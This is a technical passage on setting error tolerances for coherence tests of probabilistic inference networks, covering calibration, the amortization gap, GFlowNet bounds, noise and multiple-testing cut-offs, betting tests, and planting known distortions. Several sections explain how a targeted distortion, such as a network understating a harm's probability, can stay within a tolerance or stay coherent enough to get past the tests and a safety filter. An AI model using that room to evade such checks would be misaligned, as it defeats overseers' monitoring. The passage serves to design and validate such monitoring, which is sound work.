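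For models too large to solve exactly, a tester can use computationally intensive sampling as the reference. *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines* (Dasgupta, 2019) contrasts amortization with sampling methods that start afresh for every query. These methods discard earlier work, but with enough computation they can approach the exact posterior for each query. The reference still has errors. With 10,000 independent samples, a probability estimate near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.005, and if a sampler never reaches one explanation of the data, its estimate can be wrong even when its estimated standard error is small.

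Sampling also covers only the queries the tester chooses. If 1,000 randomly chosen queries all have errors below e, the tester can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of similar queries have errors of e or more. A distortion that affects one query in a thousand could therefore go undetected.

Simulation-based calibration needs no reference posterior. The tester draws true values from the prior, simulates data from them, and computes the network's posterior from the data. Over many repetitions, the true values should fall within the network's 50% ranges half the time, within its 90% ranges 90% of the time, and so on. Exact posteriors pass this test, but so does a network that ignores the data and returns the prior. In the rain model, the grass is wet on 41% of days, so a network that always gave 0.41 as the probability of wet grass would be perfectly calibrated, even though the correct probability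 on rainy days is 0.90. The test can reveal many faults, but passing it puts no upper limit on e.

### The amortization gap

Some of a network's error comes from answering every query with the same parameters. Cremer and colleagues (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, separated this part from the rest. They studied networks that infer hidden variables from data and return a distribution from a limited family, such as bell curves. The inference gap is the total mismatch between the network's posterior and the exact one. It has two parts:

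- The approximation gap remains even if someone finds the best member of the family for each input separately.
- The amortization gap is the additional error from using one network for all inputs.

*A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) defines the approximation and amortization gaps in terms of Kullback-Leibler divergences. If the best member of the family has a divergence of 0.03 from the exact posterior and the network's answer has a divergence of 0.05, the approximation gap is 0.03 and the amortization gap is 0.02. The tutorial summarizes the early findings as showing that both gaps contributed significantly, while *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) summarizes them as attributing most of the error to amortization.

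The tutorial mentions reducing the amortization gap by starting from the network's answer and continuing to optimize for that one query. A tester could also estimate the gap this way, by measuring how far the answer moves. Refinement can't reveal the approximation gap, because it stays within the family. These gaps also use the divergence that puts the network's distribution first, which barely changes when a network lowers an event's probability almost to zero, as the snow and late-train example showed. A small inference gap therefore doesn't rule out a large proportional understatement of an event's probability.

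### Error bounds for generative flow networks

For generative flow networks, a tester can sometimes calculate an error limit from the balance residuals, which compare forward and backward flows. Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees*, prove that if the log-ratio residual of every complete path is at most c in size, the total variation distance from the target distribution is at most

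1 − exp(−2c)

Each path's forward flow is within a factor of exp(c) of its backward flow. Summing over paths therefore puts each object's flow, and the network's total flow, within the same factor of the correct value. Dividing an object's flow by the total gives a probability within a factor of exp(2c) of the correct one, which limits the total variation distance to 1 − exp(−2c), or 0.095 when c is 0.05. The bound on each probability is also useful by itself, because it limits the log-ratio error of every object, however rare, to 2c.

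If the tester knows only that each step has a residual of at most c, the limit becomes 1 − exp(−2Lc), where L is the length of the longest path. For paths of ten steps and the same c, the limit is 0.63, which is too loose to be very useful.

Nobody can check every path in a large network, so Lei and colleagues also give a version that uses samples. The tester draws m paths using the exact target distribution and n paths from the network. If all of them have residuals of at most c, then with confidence 1 − 2α the total variation is at most

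exp(2c) − 1 + ln(1/α)/m + ln(1/α)/n

With c = 0.05, 1,000 paths of each kind and 95% confidence, the limit is 0.113. With 1,000 draws from the target, the tester could have missed paths with a combined probability of about 0.004, and the residuals on those paths could be of any size. Those paths could include a harm with a probability of 0.001.

Drawing from the exact target is also often impossible. In their hardest experiment, generating RNA sequences, Lei and colleagues instead drew from the 10,000 highest-reward sequences found so far. A certificate obtained this way covers only those sequences, unless they contain nearly all of the target's probability.

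Da Silva and colleagues bound the error that a single fault can cause. Suppose a balanced network has a total flow of 100, and a fault sends an extra 5 units through one step. The total variation from the target can't exceed 5/105, or 0.048. If the objects beyond that step hold 10% of the target's probability, the total variation is at least 0.043. If they hold 90%, it could be as low as 0.005, because the extra flow could spread over those objects in nearly the right proportions. The same local violation can therefore cause very different errors in the final answers, depending on where it occurs. To use this result, the tester has to know that there is only one fault.

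They also propose a check that took up to a thousand times less computation than the full distance. The tester takes a small batch of finished objects, rescales the network's probabilities and the target's so that each sums to 1 within the batch, and calculates the total variation between them. The average over many batches had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the full distance on one task and 0.90 on another.

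However, the check has a serious gap as an upper limit. The proven limit on total variation adds a term for the batch whose total probability is most wrong, whether or not the tester sampled that batch. With a million possible objects and batches of 100, the limit multiplies that batch's error by 5,000, so an error of 0.0002 would raise the limit to 1, where it excludes nothing.

Hu and colleagues start from the average loss instead of the largest residual. For complete paths, they show that the sum of the two Kullback-Leibler divergences between the network's distribution and the target is at most

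2 × √(2 × coverage factor × average loss)

where the loss is half the squared log-ratio residual. The coverage factor is large when the forward and backward flows disagree on paths that the sampling distribution rarely draws. With an average loss of 0.0001, the limit is 0.028 if the coverage factor is 1, but 2.8 if it is 10,000. If sampling never reaches a path on which the flows disagree, the factor is infinite. Hu and colleagues say that calculating the distribution of the disagreement is infeasible in practice.

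Lei and colleagues give an example of poor coverage. They trained networks on four-dimensional grids where nearly all the reward lies in 16 corner regions. On a grid with 32 cells per side, networks trained with trajectory balance had a total variation of 0.94 from the target, which is the value for a network that covers only one of the 16 regions. Yet the loss had fewer spikes than on a smaller grid, because the networks rarely sampled paths to the regions they had missed.

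Longer training doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Hu and colleagues identify a part of the imbalance that doesn't affect the gradient of the loss, so it can remain even when further training brings no improvement. This part is zero for a network that stores a separate parameter for every table entry. Its size is generally unknown for neural networks, and they acknowledge that the conditions behind their guarantees still need checking for those networks.

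### Average error and worst-case error

The cut-offs above require the largest error, but developers usually report an average. A common one is the excess log loss, which is the network's average logarithmic penalty minus the exact model's. It equals the average divergence from the exact answers to the network's, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

Pinsker's inequality says that the total variation between two distributions is at most √(D/2), where D is the divergence. For a yes-or-no question, total variation is simply the size of the error. An average excess log loss of 0.02 nats therefore limits the average error to √0.01, or 0.1. (Averaging before taking the square root is safe here, because the average of several square roots never exceeds the square root of the average.)

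Now suppose the network changes one answer in a thousand from a correct 0.5 to 0.3. Each of those answers adds 0.087 nats, but the average over all queries rises by only 0.00009, which is less than 0.5% of the 0.02 that the developers have already accepted.

An average excess loss of 0.02 nats is also consistent with much larger errors. If all of it came from one query in a thousand, each of those queries could have an excess loss of 20 nats. The network could then give a probability of two in a billion to an event that is certain to happen. For rare events, large relative errors could occur on every query. Giving a probability of 0.00001 to an accident whose correct probability is 0.001 adds 0.0036 nats of excess loss, so a network could do this every time and still stay below 0.02.

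Total variation over a large set of objects can hide an error in the same way. Lei and colleagues illustrate this with a tree whose leaves should all have equal probability. Suppose the tree branches three ways at each of ten levels, which gives 59,049 leaves, and the network gives one leaf a thousandth of its proper share. The total variation is about 0.00002. The squared log-ratio residual on the path to that leaf is 48, but the average over all leaves is 0.0008. A tester who samples that leaf will easily see the error, but most samples of 1,000 leaves won't include it.

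An overall average is therefore a poor basis for a threshold. A tester can set a better one by estimating e separately for each class of question that matters, such as those used in a safety filter, and taking a high percentile or the largest error within the class. This requires reference answers for each class, which may be scarce for questions about rare harms.

### Ordinary error that looks targeted

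A threshold based on typical error is easiest to defend if errors scatter randomly, but Dasgupta's results show why they may not. Her work is mainly about human judgment, but the model she proposes is a small amortized inference network trained to minimize the average divergence over a distribution of queries. Common queries have more influence on that average, so a network with limited capacity learns to answer them well at the expense of rare ones.

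Dasgupta trained the network on a task from psychology experiments. Two urns contain red and blue balls in mirrored proportions, and someone draws balls from one of them. The network receives the prior probability of each urn, the proportions and the drawn balls, and returns the probability that the balls came from a given urn. She compared its answers with the exact ones in log-odds, where zero means 50%.

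With two hidden units, the network gave almost the same answer whenever the exact log-odds were above 5 (a probability of about 99.3%), and it did the same at the other extreme. With eight hidden units, its answers were nearly exact. When 90% of the draws in training were uninformative about which urn was in use, the two-unit network's answers all lay roughly between −1 and +1 in log-odds, or between 27% and 73% in probability. It remained accurate near 50%, where most of the training queries were.

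This kind of error is systematic. It is small on familiar questions and large on unusual ones, and it pushes extreme probabilities toward the middle. LeBrun and colleagues found the opposite error in language models that underestimated the probability of rare sequences, so a tester can't assume that ordinary error always shifts the probability of rare events in the same direction.

Dasgupta also showed that the training queries determine which information a network neglects. She trained 20 simulated networks on queries where the prior was informative and the drawn ball was not, and 20 on the reverse. All of them then answered the same test questions. Exact inference adds the log-odds from the prior to the log-odds from the evidence, giving each a weight of 1. The networks used different weights:

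| Training queries | Weight on the prior | Weight on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Informative prior | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Informative evidence | 0.29 | 0.71 |

If the prior gives the first urn a 90% chance, but the ball drawn is nine times as likely under the second, the exact answer is 0.50. With the weights in the table, the first group of networks would answer about 0.79 and the second about 0.28. The 201 people in her experiment showed the same pattern more weakly.

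Either network could look to a tester as if it had a targeted distortion, even though no goal is involved. If its answers for the prior and for the probability of each color are correct, they imply 0.50, so the residual is nearly +0.3 for the first group and slightly below −0.2 for the second. The residuals would be large only when the prior and the evidence conflict, and they would always favour the same source of information.

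A source of information that never varies in training can end up having no effect on a network's answers. In another simulation, Dasgupta used a well-known problem about a witness who identifies the color of a taxi. When the proportion of taxis of each color stayed fixed during training, the network later gave the same answer whether that proportion was 15% or 85%. She calls this an extreme case, chosen for illustration, but it suggests how a network could learn to ignore the base rate of a type of accident if that rate was the same in every training query.

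The matched contrasts in the previous section compared questions of similar rarity. Dasgupta's results suggest that the tester should also match on how common each kind of question was in training, and on whether the relevant base rates varied. If the developers can retrain the network, a stronger check is to change the mix of queries or increase the network's capacity, which should move or shrink error caused by limited capacity. This check isn't conclusive either, because a distortion caused by biased data might also change with the mix, and a larger network could have new errors. *Amortized Inference Regularization* argues that an inference network with too much capacity generalizes worse.

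### The room a tolerance leaves

Any tolerance for ordinary error also allows a distortion of the same size. If a network's answers are all exact except one, which is too low by e, every answer is still within e of a coherent distribution, so the network passes every test with cut-offs derived from e. This is true whether the distortion comes from limited capacity, biased data or a goal.

A single answer can be off by more than e and still pass, because the cut-off has to allow for errors in every answer at once. If nine of the ten answers in an identity are exact, the tenth can be off by 10e. In the example of the harm with nine routes, the network could therefore pass while stating a third of the correct probability. Adding short identities that contain the same answer reduces the permitted error, since the answer then has to satisfy the strictest of them. For an answer conditional on a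 rare event, the permitted error may be so large that the test excludes almost nothing. The test places no limit on a distortion that shifts related answers together so that they stay coherent.

Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms therefore has a drawback, and the tester should consider how it affects the decisions that depend on the answers. LawZero's proposed safety filter estimates the probability of harm if the system releases a prediction and the probability of the same harm if it doesn't. It withholds the prediction if the difference is above a chosen level. Since each estimate can be off by e, the difference can be off by 2e.

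Suppose e is 0.01 and the designers want to withhold any prediction that adds more than 0.05 to the probability of harm. A filter set at 0.05 could release one that adds almost 0.07. Setting it at 0.03 would prevent this but would also withhold some predictions that add as little as 0.01. If the designers wanted a limit of 0.01, the same correction would set the filter at −0.01, which would withhold even predictions with no estimated effect on the probability of harm.

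For a limit of 0.0001, like the one in the accident example, e would have to be below 0.00005. *SelectPFN*'s best mean error was more than 500 times as large, though errors on very small probabilities may be much lower. Unless a tester can show that these errors are lower, a tolerance wide enough for ordinary error would also accept distortions large enough to defeat such a filter.

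## Deriving a threshold from noise and repeated testing

Approximation error stays the same when a tester repeats a query. Many networks' answers also vary between identical queries, so a tester who scores thousands of query sets will see some large residuals from this variation alone. The threshold has to allow for both approximation error and this variation while staying low enough to catch a real distortion.

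### Estimating noise from repeated queries

The tester asks every question in a set at least twice and calculates the residual separately for each round of answers. Approximation error is the same in every round, so subtracting one round's residual from another's cancels it and leaves only noise. If the noise is independent between rounds, the variance of this difference is twice the noise variance of a single residual, so half the average squared difference estimates the noise variance.

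*Beyond Calibration* (2026) used two rounds of questions in this way to test Jev, the commercial model that chooses between named options, because identical requests returned slightly different answers. Kato reports that the sum of Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what noise alone would produce. Noise alone would give an average gap of about 0.013, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.016 if the noise is normal.

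The tester should correct for noise by subtracting its variance from the mean squared residual, because noise adds its variance to the mean square. Subtracting 0.013 from 0.064 would understate the incoherence. Noise of that size barely changes the average size of a larger gap, because it makes the gap bigger about as often as it makes it smaller. For example, a constant gap of 0.03 would still average 0.030 with noise, and subtracting 0.013 would reduce it to 0.017.

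Repeated queries can miss rounding error, because answers that vary by less than the rounding step often come back identical. The tester can instead calculate a bound: rounding to two decimals changes an answer by at most 0.005, so rounding alone can produce a residual of up to 0.01 for a statement and its negation, and up to 0.05 for a ten-term identity. If the tester measured approximation error on rounded answers, that measurement already includes rounding error.

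### Setting the false-alarm rate

If the tester wants at most a 5% chance of flagging anything when there is only noise, the simplest correction is to test each set at a significance level of 5% divided by the number of sets. This works even if the sets share answers, because the chance of at least one false alarm never exceeds the sum of the individual chances.

| Query sets | False-alarm rate per set | One-sided cut-off, in standard deviations |
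|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005% | 4.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000005% | 5.3 |

With 10,000 sets and a noise standard deviation of 0.02, the cut-off is 0.088, or about 4.4 standard deviations. Testing each set at an uncorrected 5% rate would flag about 500 of them by chance. Catching errors in both directions raises the cut-off to about 4.6 standard deviations.

The full threshold for one set is:

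limit from approximation error + limit from rounding + cut-off × noise standard deviation / √(number of rounds)

For a statement and its negation, with each answer accurate to within 0.01 before rounding to two decimals, the first two terms are 0.020 and 0.010. If the noise in one residual has a standard deviation of 0.02 and the tester averages four rounds, the third term is 0.044 and the threshold is 0.074. A hundred rounds would lower the threshold to 0.039, but no number of rounds could bring it below 0.030.

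These cut-offs assume that the tester knows the noise well. If the tester estimates it separately for each set from ten rounds, the cut-off of 4.4 standard deviations rises to about 8.8 estimated standard deviations, because some sets will have an estimate that is far too low. With only two rounds per set, it rises to more than 60,000. Pooling the estimates from 100 similar sets with two rounds each lowers it to about 4.65. The sets must be similar because the standard deviation of an average of n yes-or-no samples, √[p(1 − p)/n], is five times as large at a probability of 0.50 as at 0.01.

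The cut-offs also assume that the noise stays normal far into its tails, and an occasional garbled response would break that assumption. The tester can't easily check this, since normal noise should exceed 4.4 standard deviations only once in 200,000 residuals. Retesting avoids most of this problem. At a first cut-off of 3 standard deviations, noise alone flags about 14 of 10,000 sets. The tester then repeats the questions in the flagged sets and applies a cut-off of 2.7 to the new answers alone, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at about 5%. Because so few sets need retesting, the tester can run a hundred rounds on each. A single set shifted by four standard deviations would be flagged 84% of the time in the first stage and, once flagged, would almost certainly be flagged again in the retest, while a single cut-off of 4.4 would catch it only 34% of the time.

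The correction has to cover every test, including repeats of the whole exercise. A developer who tests an unchanged, coherent but noisy network every week at a 5% rate has a 93% chance of at least one false positive in a year. Kato fixed his seven main tests in advance and ran each at 0.05/7, so that the chance of any false positive was at most 5%.

### Where the 0.01 cut-off comes from

A tester who hasn't measured the noise can assume a value for it. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* does this in its frequentist metric, which divides a gap by the sampling error of an imagined forecaster who runs n simulations. The paper works out this error for each law, leaving n out of the score and using it only to set the cut-off.

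For the product rule, with answers a for R, b for "W given R" and c for "R and W", the score is:

|ab − c| / √[ab(a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)) + c(1 − c) + 0.001]

The paper sets n at 400 and allows 2.58 standard deviations, which corresponds to a 99% confidence level, so its cut-off is 2.58/√400, or 0.129. The rain network's answers of 0.30, 0.90 and 0.24 pass with a score of 0.05, about one standard deviation. Answers of 0.50 and 0.59 for a statement and its negation also pass, with a score of 0.128, but 0.50 and 0.60 fail.

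But the authors chose the value of 400 to make the frequentist cut-off agree with their cut-off of 0.01 for logarithmic arbitrage in simple cases. They say it isn't an estimate of any forecaster's noise, and they leave such estimates to future work. They set the 0.01 cut-off to match a forecaster who gives the Republican and Democratic parties a combined 110% chance of winning the US presidential election. Both cut-offs therefore depend on one judgment about how large a gap is too large.

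The two cut-offs don't agree closely for every law. On the questions from forecasting platforms, o1-mini failed the complement test on 58% of sets by the arbitrage cut-off and 61% by the frequentist one, but it failed the total probability test on 47% by the arbitrage cut-off and 69% by the frequentist one.

How surprising a total of 110% should be depends on the forecaster. If a network answers each question by averaging n new independent samples, the sum of two answers near 0.5 has a standard deviation of about √(0.5/n).

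| Samples behind each answer | Standard deviation of the sum | A gap of 0.10, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.100 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 0.050 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 14 |

With 50 samples, a perfectly coherent model would produce a gap of at least 0.10 about a third of the time. With 200, a gap of 0.10 is two standard deviations, which might persuade someone who tested only one set. Someone who tested 10,000 sets would need nearly 1,000 samples per answer to distinguish the same gap from noise. The 0.01 cut-off is a reasonable convention for comparing forecasters, but a tester can't use it to determine whether a particular network's violation is noise.

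### Networks whose answers never vary

The noise estimate for a deterministic network is zero, so a threshold based on noise alone would also be zero, and every trained network would fail. The tolerance therefore has to come from approximation error and rounding.

A coherent network would give equivalent wordings of a question the same answer, so any variation created by rewording is itself a violation. If a tester treats this variation as noise when setting the threshold, other violations can pass. In Potash's study, Gemini 3.8 Flash's rewording noise was 0.50 in log-odds. A cut-off of 4.4 times that would let an answer of 0.90 pass where the network's other answers implied 0.50.

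A better source of variation is the choice of questions. The tester can compare the residual for a suspect set with those for similar harmless sets. If only chance distinguishes the sets, the probability that the suspect set's residual is larger than those of all 199 harmless sets is 1 in 200. This comparison requires no assumption about how the errors are distributed, but it takes a lot of questions. To reach the rate of 0.0005% per set in the table above, the tester would need 199,999 harmless sets. The method therefore suits testing a few suspicions chosen in advance better than searching through thousands of sets.

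### Why a tolerance takes more data

Given enough data, a test of whether a violation is exactly zero will reject any trained network. Testing whether the violation exceeds a tolerance is more useful, but it takes more data because the tester has to distinguish two values that are closer together.

Suppose the noise in one residual has a standard deviation of 0.02. Distinguishing a true residual of zero from one of 0.03, with a 5% chance of error either way, requires averaging over five rounds. Distinguishing 0.02 from 0.03 at the same error rate requires 44 rounds, because the difference is a third as large and the number of rounds needed is proportional to the inverse square of the difference.

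The cost can be much higher when the tester compares whole distributions and can only draw samples from them, as with a generative flow network that produces finished objects without reporting their probabilities. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, worked out how many samples this takes. The tester has a reference distribution over n outcomes and wants to know whether the sampled distribution is within ε₁ of it or at least ε₂ away, where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences. Up to constants and one factor of log n, the number of samples is

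√n/ε₂² + (n/log n) × max{ε₁/ε₂², (ε₁/ε₂²)²}

The next table applies the formula to a million outcomes, with ε₂ at 0.1 and the constants ignored.

| Tolerated distance, ε₁ | Samples, in rough proportion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 107,000 |
| 0.01 | 172,000 |
| 0.05 | 1,900,000 |

A very small tolerance requires almost no extra samples, while a tolerance of half the distance to be detected requires nearly 20 times as many samples as zero tolerance. A tester that tolerates no difference only needs reliable evidence that one exists, but a tester with a large tolerance has to estimate the total difference, which may consist of many tiny differences spread over a million outcomes. Canonne and colleagues also give an algorithm that doesn't need to know the tolerance, ε₁, in advance and tolerates as much difference as the number of samples allows.

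The formula doesn't apply to a network that outputs its probabilities, because the tester can read them directly. But it suggests that testers should query a probability table's cells when they can, rather than estimate the table from samples.

### Tests that can stop at any time

The thresholds above assume that the tester decides how much data to collect before starting. A tester who keeps adding queries until something looks significant will eventually raise a false alarm. Reason and colleagues avoid this with a test based on betting, which stays valid no matter when the tester stops.

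The test applies to networks that update on new data. Each round is one of the updates used for the incoherence ratio. If the network is coherent, the movements in its prediction average to zero. The tester starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and, before each round, bets that the next movement will point in the average direction of the earlier ones. Each round multiplies the wealth by 1 + λb, where b measures how far the prediction moved in that direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. The stake λ is at most one-half and depends only on earlier rounds.

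If the network is coherent, each bet is fair on average, so the tester's wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore check after every round and reject coherence as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

In the late-train example, the network's prediction rises from 0.20 to 0.50 after snow and otherwise stays the same. At the maximum stake, each snowy block multiplies the wealth by about 1.11 and the other blocks leave it unchanged, so the wealth reaches 20 after about 30 snowy blocks. With a 10% chance of snow, that takes roughly 300 updates, plus some at the start while the test learns the direction and the stake. If the network gave snow a probability of 1%, the test would need about 3,000 updates.

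The tester usually wants to check many targets at once. One update moves the predictions for all of them, so their results are dependent and multiplying their wealths would not be valid. Reason and colleagues average the wealths instead. If only one of L targets is incoherent, its wealth has to reach at most 20L, which adds log L to the evidence required. For 64 targets, the single incoherent prediction in the train example would need about 71 snowy blocks instead of 30. Averaging loses much less sensitivity than the pooled incoherence ratio, which one bad point among 64 barely changed.

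The test has a noise floor of 0.00000001, below which it places no bet. Despite the name, the floor is only a guard against dividing by a number close to zero, and far too small to serve as a tolerance. The test asks whether the network is exactly coherent, so with enough updates it will reject almost any approximation. Its results for the sparse Gaussian processes and the amortized network incTNP show how quickly:

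| Model | Incoherence ratio | Tasks rejected within 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Gaussian process | 0 | 0% |
| Sparse, 10 fixed points | 0.124 | 99% |
| Sparse, 16 fixed points | 0.040 | 83% |
| Sparse, 22 fixed points | 0.013 | 40% |
| incTNP | 0.013 | 99% |
| Sparse, 20 points selected again | 0.0022 | 29% |
| Sparse, 22 points selected again | 0.00014 | 2% |

The incTNP and the sparse process with 22 fixed points have the same ratio but very different rejection rates. The speed of the test depends mainly on the absolute size of the average shift, while the ratio compares that shift with the spread of the updates. The last row shows that a network can pass without being coherent.

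When the tester can only sample a network's predictions, the test needs new samples of the current prediction in every round. If the tester reuses one batch, that batch's sampling error looks like a constant shift, and the test will eventually reject a coherent network.

Kato describes a betting test with a tolerance, τ, for networks that answer sets of related questions about a stream of inputs. Each set multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1 + λ(d − τ), where λ is the stake and d is the bettor's worst-case profit on that set, so the wealth tends to grow only if the average profit exceeds τ. If every set yields a profit of 0.03 and the stake is at its maximum, the wealth reaches 20 after about 200 sets when τ is zero and after about 600 when τ is 0.02. The tester can also run the test for many values of τ together and report the largest one rejected, which gives a lower limit on the violation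 without a threshold chosen beforehand.

This version applies the tolerance to an average over sets, which can hide a distortion limited to a few classes of questions. To find one, the tester has to test each class separately and correct for the number of classes.

### Scores that jump when answers are rounded

A threshold is hard to defend if a trivial change in the answers can move the score across it. Kato shows that this can happen with a lower bound on ordinary calibration error.

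Suppose two kinds of input are equally common. A network gives 0 for A and 0.499 for "not A" on the first kind, and 1 and 0.501 on the second. A bettor who can see only the answer to the question being bet on can still tell the two kinds apart, because 0.499 and 0.501 differ. The bettor can prove a calibration error of just over 1/4 by buying "not A" at 0.499, selling it at 0.501, and making matching bets on A. Rounding to two decimals turns both answers for "not A" into 0.50, which gives the first two rows of Kato's earlier four-row example. A perfectly calibrated network could produce those rows, so the provable error falls to zero.

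The average distance from the answers to the coherent set stays near 1/4 throughout, so the jump affects only a tester who uses incoherence to prove ordinary miscalibration. Kato proves that the jump can occur only when the questions are logically linked.

His remedy is to stop the stakes from changing abruptly. If a stake can change by at most H times the change in the answer, the bettor must place nearly the same bet at 0.499 and 0.501. The next table generalizes the example to answers of 0.5 − δ and 0.5 + δ for "not A", with H set to 5.

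| δ | Exact bound | Smoothed bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.251 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.255 | 0.013 |
| 0.1 | 0.300 | 0.150 |
| 0.2 | 0.350 | 0.350 |

The smoothed bound moves gradually, but at small δ it is far below the exact bound. Kato proves that this loss is unavoidable, since no stable bound can stay within a fixed factor of the exact one. Smoothing never turns a positive bound into zero, but it can make the bound so small that detecting it takes a great deal of data. A larger H recovers more of the exact bound but makes the smoothed bound less stable. For answers with two decimals, H = 200 recovers the exact bound in full, but the bound can then move by up to 201 times the average change in the answers.

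The problem also arises with real networks. The DeBERTa classifier almost never returned the same probability twice, so each answer identified its input. On the encyclopedia entries, the exact bound calculated from the sample was higher than every estimate of the calibration error that used the correct labels, which shouldn't happen with a valid lower bound. Testers can check for this problem by rounding the answers a little further and recalculating the score.

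### Planting distortions of known size

All these calculations depend on assumptions about noise, independence and approximation error. The most direct way to check a finished test is to plant distortions in a network and count how many the test detects.

The tester can estimate detection rates with the least computation by editing the recorded answers. The tester lowers a chosen class of probabilities by a known amount and recalculates every score, then repeats this for different sizes of shift and numbers of affected sets. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate shows the trade-off at each possible threshold. For one set shifted by 0.08 among 10,000, with noise of 0.02, a test on the largest residual would detect the shift 23% of the time at a 1% false-alarm rate, 34% at 5% and 46% at 20%.

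A useful report gives the smallest distortion that the test catches at a stated reliability. For the same 10,000 sets, normal noise and a 5% false-alarm rate, these are the smallest shifts caught 90% of the time:

| Sets shifted | Using the largest residual | Using the signed mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.113 | none |
| 10 | 0.072 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.048 | 0.059 |
| 1,000 | 0.031 | 0.006 |

A real network's values will be worse wherever its errors are larger or less regular than this. Testers should also plant proportional errors in small probabilities, such as 0.001 lowered to 0.00001, because neither column covers such errors.

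Edited answers are the easiest distortions to detect because the edit leaves every related answer unchanged. A harder check is to retrain a copy of the network so that it understates one kind of harm. Retraining may also shift related answers, so some distortions may be coherent enough to pass. Someone other than the tester should choose the distortions, and the tester should fix the threshold before seeing them. Even if the test catches all of 20 independently distorted copies, the tester can be 95% confident only that it catches at least 86% of distortions of that kind.

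Clean controls matter as much, because flawed questions cause some false alarms. When Kato tested a perfectly calibrated and coherent synthetic predictor with one possible label left off the list, the test reported miscalibration. *Beyond Calibration* checked for a similar problem with labels such as "contradiction", where "not contradiction" is close to a double negative that a model may misread. Correcting for noise doesn't remove errors like these, because they recur every time the tester asks the question.

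Reason and colleagues come close to a validation of this kind with the rejection rates they report for sparse Gaussian processes. They varied the quality of the approximation in known steps and measured how often the test detected the error, and they included an amortized network. But those errors came from a coarse approximation and weren't confined to a chosen class of answers, so the results don't show the smallest targeted distortion that a tester could expect to catch in an amortized inference network.
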